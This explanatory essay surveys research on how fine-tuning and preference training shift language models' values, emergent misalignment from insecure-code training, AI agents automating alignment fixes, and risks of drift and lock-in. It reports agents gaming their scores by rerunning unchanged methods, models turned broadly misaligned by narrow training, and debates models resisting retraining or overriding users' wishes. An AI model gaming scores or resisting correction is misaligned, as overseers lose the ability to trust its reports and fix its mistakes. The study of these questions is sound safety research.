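The experiments began with four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. One dataset, WildChat, supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations with an older chatbot. Training on these examples raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9 percent of training, which is about 540 steps or 70,000 examples. The researchers tested the model only every 500 steps, so the change may have come sooner.

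A second dataset, Alpaca, has about 47,000 machine-written tasks and answers. Training on it barely changed the same model's neutrality but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. The models evidently adopted the stances in their training examples, since 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Nobody had assembled either dataset to teach opinions. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62 percent were refusals by the chatbot rather than attempts at balance.

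Developers usually follow fine-tuning with preference training, which trains the model to favor whichever of two answers to a request is marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two standard datasets, each with about 61,000 pairs of answers. The models' opinions mostly stayed where fine-tuning had left them. The researchers call the changes minimal, which is fair for most of the results, but one method raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

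They attribute the lack of movement to the data. In most pairs, the better answer differs from the worse one in length, tone or style but takes much the same stance, so the model learns little about which stance to prefer. To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and then trained models toward each side. The table shows how much the probability of the favored stance changed in the smaller Llama model, which had already been trained on WildChat.

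| Subject and favored stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

The three methods use the same pairs differently. PPO trains the model to maximize

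reward − β × distance from the starting model

so a large β ties the model to the values it already has. When the researchers lowered β, opinions moved further. DPO has no separate reward. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. SimPO drops the reference point and largely stops once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

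DPO's effect on the model's stance on immigration took 400 to 500 training steps of 32 pairs each, with the pairs spread over all eleven subjects. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens a leaning the model already has and only partly overcomes a contrary one. That description fits the results on the death penalty better than those on abortion, where the model moved about equally far in both directions.

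### Five training paths

Liu and colleagues later worked entirely with sharply opposed answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), they took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They wrote 25 versions of each training question, which gave them between 1,300 and 2,500 examples for each pair of groups. They then varied the share of examples that carried each group's answer, from none to all in steps of 10 percent, and measured the result as follows:

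agreement with Democrats = answers matching Democrats ÷ (answers matching Democrats + answers matching Republicans)

Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each went through five training paths. One path used only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other four followed SFT with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO, like An and Du's training, samples several answers and reinforces those that score above average.

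On questions that the training had covered, the models leaned the same way as the political examples they were trained on, but more strongly. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged over the uneven mixtures of examples.

| Training path | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 13.8 | 14.6 | 16.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.9 | 17.3 | 16.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 11.4 | 1.9 | 13.1 |
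| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 0.2 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 17.3 | 17.6 | 8.1 |

If Llama exaggerated every mixture of examples by its average amount under SFT, training it on 70 percent Democratic examples would make it side with Democrats about 84 percent of the time. The order of the training methods made a large difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO leaves a model so confident that its sampled answers are nearly all the same, which gives GRPO little to compare. The models leaned the same way, but less strongly, on questions the training had not covered. The exaggeration largely disappeared when they reasoned before answering.

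The researchers then tried to undo these preferences. They started with eleven versions of Llama, ranging from complete agreement with Republicans to almost complete agreement with Democrats. A second round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 2,500 examples, in a roughly even mixture, brought all eleven back to the middle. With DPO, an even mixture left most of the original lean in place, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers. When versions had been through both SFT and DPO, no mixture used in a final round of GRPO restored the balance in four of the eleven Llama versions and eight of the eleven OLMo versions.

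Both studies found that supervised fine-tuning readily sets a model's opinions and that DPO tends to preserve part of the opinions the model already has. Their results on preference training seem to conflict, because it barely moved opinions in Bhatia and colleagues' main experiments but often strengthened them in Liu and colleagues'. Most of this difference comes from the data. Liu and colleagues always set one group's answer against the other's, while Bhatia and colleagues did so only in their artificial pairs. The settings also differed. Bhatia and colleagues' PPO penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, while Liu and colleagues set that penalty to zero in GRPO.

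Neither study measures how strongly values from pretraining resist change. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately excluded pretraining from their study. Liu and colleagues could not measure their models' opinions before fine-tuning, because the models almost always chose the first option listed.

### Harm learned from flawed code

Opinions can also spread from one model to another through training on unrelated questions. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 arithmetic problems, general knowledge questions or sentence puzzles, and then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the partisan lean in every combination the researchers tried.

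The more alarming case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow kind of bad conduct produces many other kinds. Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported the experiments with insecure code that Marks and colleagues used to support their account of personas. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and training on secure code did not produce it.

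The training set was small. *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, a post by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, gives its size as 6,000 pairs of questions and insecure answers. Developers routinely use far larger sets to teach a model ordinary skills.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often models gave misaligned answers after being fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports instead of code. The models answered 168 prompts from outside those subjects eight times each. Their answers were misaligned 26.8 percent of the time after the medical training, 34.5 percent after the financial training and 27.3 percent after the sports training. The change had probably spread further than these figures suggest, because each model had also become more inclined toward the harmful answer in nine of ten prepared pairs. Ten pairs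 is a small sample, and the medical model had written the answers.

A model's values can change early in training. In one set of training runs on insecure code, models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions after 40 steps. When training stopped at step 8, they had learned the coding task and still behaved well elsewhere. A developer who watches only progress on the task could therefore keep training after the model has learned it, until the model becomes misaligned.

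*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) found that an internal pattern associated with a toxic character sometimes revealed that training was causing misalignment before tests of the model's answers did. The researchers also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training, so it isn't limited to supervised fine-tuning or to the breakdown of earlier safety training.

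Reversing the change took even less data. In the same OpenAI work, a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior, even when they were unrelated to alignment. The 6,000 insecure examples were the size of a dataset, not the minimum needed to do harm, so these figures don't show that repairing a model takes a tenth of the effort of corrupting it.

Tennant, Timm and their co-workers instead tried to repair a misaligned Llama model by training it on machine-written texts that portray AI positively. A reader of their post objected that the model might simply be forgetting the insecure code, in which case ordinary text would have worked as well. OpenAI's success with unrelated examples is compatible with that objection. If the reader is right, repairing a model with a few hundred examples shows how shallowly it had learned the bad behavior, but provides much less evidence of how quickly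 a model that had never been decent could become so.

### Corrections devised by machines

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for methods of training faults out of a small open model. For each of ten faults, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. The faults included deception, power seeking, leaking personal information and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs.

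Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor and received a score. It posted the result for the other four to build on and then began again, for up to 48 hours. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and on each of them Chen and colleagues calculated:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

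A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

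For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on another benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the original. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea.

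That comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it was partly luck. The corrections were also incomplete. In two comparisons on caving in to users, the full team of agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

A further trial was closer to commercial practice. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. This version had received some of its alignment training, but not most of it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score in an automated behavioral audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Tülu 3, an openly documented set of training methods, used roughly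 300,000 preference pairs, but those had to serve many purposes, while the 2,400 examples targeted the ten faults that the audit measured. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't extend to alignment as a whole.

Monitoring detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In about two thirds of those 39, an agent reran an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts.

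Agents can search this quickly only when a reliable test already exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that when people find the work hard to judge, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither the agents nor the people notice, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't safe. Some faults may also appear only when a model works continuously for days. Each attempt to correct them would need a long test, and an agent that now tries dozens of ideas in a weekend might manage only a few.

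### How firmly a quick lesson holds

More examples don't necessarily change a model more. Under DPO, Bhatia and colleagues' 9,453 opposed pairs changed opinions much more than 61,000 ordinary pairs did, and larger training sets did not raise the scores of Chen and colleagues' agents. A small set can be enough if every example clearly distinguishes the value being taught from its alternative. This also applies to harmful sets, such as examples of insecure code that the user never asked for, which give a very clear signal.

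How well a value lasts depends partly on when in training the model learned it. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama that all leaned Democratic after three rounds of training but had leaned differently after the first. They told some to disregard the question and give the Republican answer, and fine-tuned others on Republican answers. The table shows how often the models switched to the Republican answer on questions where they had agreed with Democrats.

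| Lean after the first round | Switched when told to | Switched after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

The converted models kept their new values when instructed to act against them, but they were by far the easiest to retrain. Some of the old preference had apparently survived the conversion. The difference in the last column was much smaller in models with only two rounds of training, so the exact figures warrant caution. Still, a developer who tested a converted model only by pressing it to misbehave, as Singh did with villainous personas, could easily overestimate how well its new values would survive further training.

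Pretraining seems to make some changes easier than others. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the internal patterns that misalignment training strengthens to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening single patterns directly, without training, made well-behaved models misaligned in up to 62 percent of answers. Adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal.

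*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work that found that models taught different bad lessons also tend to change in nearly the same internal direction. The paper compares ways of preventing this change. A mild penalty on the patterns linked to misalignment had failed by the second pass through the data because training bypassed it. Completely blocking the relevant part of the model's activity still worked after a second pass.

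Good conduct can draw on pretraining too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that narrow training on bad examples also weakens patterns associated with a helpful assistant, and that strengthening some of them again can restore good behavior. If quick moral training mostly strengthens a character the model already has, further training can weaken it just as quickly.

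A model that can be taught values quickly can also lose them quickly, but mainly when somebody trains it again, for whatever purpose, since its network doesn't change in between. Later training wiped out the advantage of Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents about animal welfare, while the effects of Anthropic's constitutional documents survived a round of training that rewarded good conduct. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is what developers would most need to know before relying on a correction that took 60 hours.

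## What rapid changes of value would mean

People's values usually change far more slowly than a model's can. Parents pass on their own values with small alterations, friends and public arguments persuade some adults, and younger people with different views gradually replace those who die. American opinion on same-sex marriage is one of the fastest changes on record. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) reports that support rose from 11.6 percent in 1988 to 59.2 percent in 2016. Rosenfeld compared 483 attitudes in the General Social Survey, which has repeated many of its questions to Americans since 1972, and by his main measure none of the others moved as far. The median attitude shifted by about a quarter of a point a year, a rate at which the change on same-sex marriage would have taken nearly two centuries.

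The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* describes a more typical case. In 1972, 42 percent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries. By 2019 only a quarter did, though opinion within each generation had hardly changed. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, call this pattern "settled dispositions", in which people form their views when young and mostly keep them. They studied answers to 56 questions in eight countries and found that generational replacement mattered most on subjects that people find hard to discuss. This may be because adults seldom hear reasons to reconsider their views on those subjects.

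Acceptance of gay people is an exception, because many adults changed their minds. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separated the two sources of change as follows:

changed minds = yearly change among people born in the same year × years elapsed

replacement = difference in acceptance per birth year × rise in the average birth year

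They used a question about same-sex relations rather than marriage because the survey had asked it for longer. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with such relations rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. People changing their minds accounted for 58 percent of the rise, and younger generations replacing older ones accounted for 37 percent. The shares don't add up to exactly 100 because the method fits straight lines to the data. For same-sex marriage, Big Think reports that replacement explained only about a third of the change between 1988 and 2006.

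Average acceptance barely moved before 1991 because two opposite trends nearly cancelled out. Replacement added 4.8 points, while people already in the population became less accepting, which subtracted 4.6 points.

### How friendships can change a society

In a 2013 Pew poll, about a third of the people who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay, according to The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues have used their model of moral learning to study how such friendships could change a whole society. A learner in the model fits her principles to her feelings about individuals by reducing this mismatch:

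mismatch = sum over people of (how much she cares − how much her principles say she should)²

Suppose a man's principles give gay people a weight of 2 out of 10, and he then discovers that a close friend, whom he values at 10, is gay. He also knows three gay men whom he values at 2 each. The mismatch between his principles and how he values these four men, measured as the sum of squared differences, is 8², or 64. If one weight has to cover all four, raising it to 4 reduces the mismatch as far as possible, to 48. He now gives the other three men twice the weight he did before, though nothing about them has changed.

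Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated this over many generations. At first, the agents cared mainly about relatives and their own group. Each new generation inferred the values of the previous one from its behavior, largely adopted them, and formed some new attachments. When a quarter of the agents became attached to somebody chosen at random, impartial values prevailed after three generations. With 15 percent it took many generations, and with 5 percent little changed. When agents mostly met members of their own group, impartial values took about ten generations to prevail, even when a quarter of agents formed random attachments. If the agents didn't adjust their principles to fit their feelings, almost nothing changed.

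Three generations is 75 years or more, much longer than Americans took to change their views on same-sex marriage. The simulation is slower partly because it revises values only when a new generation arrives, while real adults also changed their minds. The model also lets people easily avoid changing their values. The man in the example could decide that his friend is a special case, or like him less.

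In another simulation, a society that began with impartial values kept them even when its members formed attachments mainly within their own groups. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a "moral ratchet", because someone who already values everyone has no need to revise her principles when she befriends a member of her own group. But this simulation included only positive attachments, and in their model hatred of an individual can narrow a learner's principles. Real societies can become less impartial. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that support in Gallup's polls fell from 71 percent in 2022 and 2023 to 65 percent in May 2026, mostly because of a decline among Republicans. The latest poll has a margin of error of 4 points, so the drop is only slightly larger than chance could produce between two such polls.

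### One update, every copy

A developer can change a model's values and then replace every copy in use within days. Versions also follow one another quickly; OpenAI shelved one version of Astra in late September 2026 and released the next in mid-November. The experiments on small models showed that a few hundred training steps can move a model's stated opinion on immigration about as far as American opinion on same-sex marriage moved in 28 years.

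One benefit of slow change is that people with the old values and people with the new ones live side by side and argue. In 1988 a small minority was already making the case for same-sex marriage, and in 2016 a large minority still opposed it. After an artificial agent is updated, there may be no copy still in use that defends the earlier view. However, the developer can keep the old version and restore it exactly, which a society cannot do with an earlier generation.

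### Quick repairs

The most hopeful consequence is that developers could correct moral faults in days, as the repairs by OpenAI and by Chen and colleagues' agents suggest. By comparison, a company that discovers a habit of dishonesty among its staff could spend years correcting it.

But a quick correction is only as good as the judgment of whoever decides what counts as a fault. A developer in 1988 who wanted a model to match majority opinion would probably have trained out any support for same-sex marriage within a week, because most of the country opposed it. Most Americans now support it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), an interview with Lucas Perry, Railton notes more generally that average opinion today differs greatly from that of two or three hundred years ago, and that people think it has improved in some ways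 and could improve further. A developer therefore can't use an opinion poll to determine what a model ought to value.

This objection is much weaker for faults that nearly everyone recognizes, such as lying about finished work. Rapid change is most valuable for correcting these faults and most dangerous on questions where the people making the correction may be wrong.

### Drift that nobody notices

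A model's values could also change without anyone choosing it. The training on insecure code caused an abrupt change of this kind, but gradual drift may be harder to detect. Suppose a model reports its work honestly in 90 percent of jobs, and each monthly update lowers this by one point. The developer tests every version on 1,000 jobs and compares it with the previous one. Chance alone can make two results differ by about 2.6 points, so each monthly drop could pass for chance, even though after a year the model is honest in 78 percent of jobs.

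The economist Robin Hanson argues that when human values change quickly and few rival cultures remain for comparison, harmful norms can spread widely before anything eliminates them. A handful of models with enormous numbers of users would pose a similar risk.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the best reply. It accepts that a system whose values consist of many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to, might change as it learned new things. But it argues that an institution determined to prevent this drift probably could. The institution could reset its systems often, or have an unused saved copy judge a new situation. It could also put hard questions to many copies with slightly different experiences and take a majority vote. If five copies each misjudge a case one time in ten, independently, the majority will be wrong less than one time in a hundred.

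Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes, so it fails if one flawed dataset has shifted all five in the same direction. Saved copies are more useful in that case. In the example, comparing the latest version with the one from a year earlier would reveal the 12-point fall immediately. Defending against slow drift therefore takes fairly little effort, provided developers know which values to measure. If they had been testing only for blackmail, they would have missed the fall.

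Drift is not always bad. No one planned the change in American opinion for the country as a whole, and someone from 1973 might well have called it a decline, but most Americans today would be glad that nobody had been able to undo it.

### Values that outlast their makers

Finnveden and colleagues are more concerned with the opposite danger, that somebody will fix one set of values for good. They call this lock-in, and claim that AGI would make it technically feasible for institutions to pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years.

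They argue that written laws lose much of what their authors meant, but the institution could consult a stored artificial mind about how that mind's original values applied to a new case, and error correction could keep the copy exact. If developers learned to give AI systems the goals they intended, such systems could do all the institution's work without human staff, who have aims of their own. Resetting the systems and having them vote would prevent drift from within. If most of the world's economic and military powers also backed the institution, it could prevent anyone else from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

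The figures on generations make this more worrying. More than a third of the change in American attitudes to same-sex relations came from younger generations replacing older ones, and the share is probably larger for most attitudes. Stored minds don't die, so a government or company that relied on them would lose one of the main ways societies have corrected their ancestors' mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues list human immortality among the conditions that might stabilize the world's values even without deliberate effort.

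They say this is feasible but don't claim it is likely. They admit that nobody yet knows how to give an advanced system exactly the goals its makers intend, and that almost nobody may want an institution whose aims its founders could never change. If careful moral thought leads everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to engage in it would stay fixed on different ones. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a writer whose essay series had relied on lock-in calls the series' treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Hanson had criticized the series on this point on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

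A few thousand training examples can change the values of today's models, so for now entrenchment would come from control over training rather than from the models themselves. Whoever had that control could restore the chosen values whenever they shifted, and could refuse to let anyone else correct them. This could do harm even if it lasted only decades. If one company's model had advised most Americans from 1988 onwards, and the company had kept the model's views at that year's average, public opinion might have changed much more slowly.

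The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted a safer order of events, which Perry summarizes in the interview. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to almost nothing, without fixing any particular values. It would then take a long time to reflect on what is good before remaking the world on a large scale. Railton doesn't object to this "long reflection", though he isn't sure he understands it.

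### Tests that arrive too late

If training keeps getting faster and checking doesn't, people could come to depend on models that nobody has properly examined. Suppose a developer finishes a new version every eight weeks and a thorough check takes twelve. Even with enough staff to check several versions at once, each result will arrive four weeks after the next version is ready. The developer can delay each release and fall behind competitors who don't wait, or release first and learn about any faults later.

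Computers can speed up checking too. Finnveden and colleagues expect developers to test AI systems in large numbers of simulated situations, including high-stakes ones, and perhaps to read their thoughts directly. Checking could keep pace with training for faults that show up within a single job.

It will probably fall behind on faults that take months to appear and on work that people find hard to judge. But the lag isn't inevitable, because a developer can choose to wait, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests went badly.

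### Railton on unfinished values

Railton thinks machines should learn the practices people share for criticizing moral views, such as asking whether a rule gives equal weight to everyone it affects, and then take part in the criticism. He thinks developers should not try to give machines a finished set of values, because people don't have one. They disagree with one another and have been wrong before. He hopes AI may correct some human beliefs about ethics, just as it may correct beliefs about medicine or the universe.

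Railton applies this to both people and machines. When Perry speaks of humanity shaping the future as "we" see fit, Railton answers that he isn't sure he knows what is fit. He expects artificial agents to have interests of their own, and he wants the "we" eventually to include them. He favors a path that leaves people and machines free to keep developing instead of tying both to present convictions.

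This freedom requires machines that sometimes disagree with their users. Railton imagines a system that looks after an old man and detects a worrying vital sign, which the man doesn't want his doctor to know about. A system that simply adopted his preferences would keep quiet. Railton wants one that can assess whether silence is in the man's interest, though its assessment might be wrong.

Perry asks how to weigh the benefits of such independence against the catastrophe that could follow if developers introduced it too quickly and got it wrong. "Wish I had an answer," Railton replies, but he warns that machines with no moral judgment of their own would obey anyone who controlled them, including people with malicious aims. This is a strong argument against perfect obedience, but it doesn't show how much independence is safe. Railton's own standard is that a machine should be at least as likely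 as people to get moral questions right, but nobody knows how to measure that on the questions where people disagree most.

### Firm enough to trust, open enough to correct

A model that anyone can talk out of its values is useless as a bookkeeper or a carer. Greater stability protects against villainous personas and accidental drift, but it also makes mistakes in those values harder to correct and helps whoever chose the values.

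Children roughly strike this balance. Railton says that if a substitute teacher tells young children to raise their hands before speaking, they do it, but if she tells them to jab the next child with a pencil, they refuse because it would hurt. He suggests something similar for machines, which would hold a few core convictions more confidently and be ready to learn about the rest.

A model could have the right core values and still apply them badly, for example by refusing to pass on a patient's records to a surgeon who needs them. How it holds to those values therefore matters. A model might refuse to forge an invoice but do nothing to prevent its developer from retraining it. Refusing in this way protects people from misuse in everyday work and still lets the developer correct the model's mistakes.

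A model's refusals give no protection against a malicious developer, who could train them away. A model that resisted retraining might stop such a person, but it would resist an honest developer just as much, and today nobody can be confident enough in a model's values to want that. For now, it is probably better to keep models correctable and put safeguards on the people who correct them.

### What the safeguards cost

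Developers can publish the values they intend a model to have, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. Outsiders can then criticize the choice and notice when it changes, so publication mainly guards against values becoming entrenched unnoticed. It costs little money, but it ties the developer to wording that may prove mistaken and gives critics a text to cite at every lapse. Publishing the intended values also doesn't show how the model behaves.

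Testing after every change catches faults that a new version introduces. Checking one release for one-in-a-thousand faults would take about 100 hours of human judgment, so checking six releases a year would take about 600 hours, which any large company could manage. Much rarer faults would take far too long to find by hand, so developers would have to rely on other models as judges.

Storing old versions for comparison costs almost nothing, but the danger is giving them too much authority. A panel of copies saved in 1988 and asked every year whether two men should be able to marry would presumably have kept voting no. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution that wanted to avoid all drift might have to stop its systems from doing philosophy.

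Releasing models more slowly gives people time to find and debate problems, but it also delays the benefits of each new model, including its moral improvements. If a developer spends two extra months checking a repaired model, the faulty one stays in use during that time. The developer could make an exception for urgent repairs, but someone would then have to decide, perhaps within a day, which changes were repairs.
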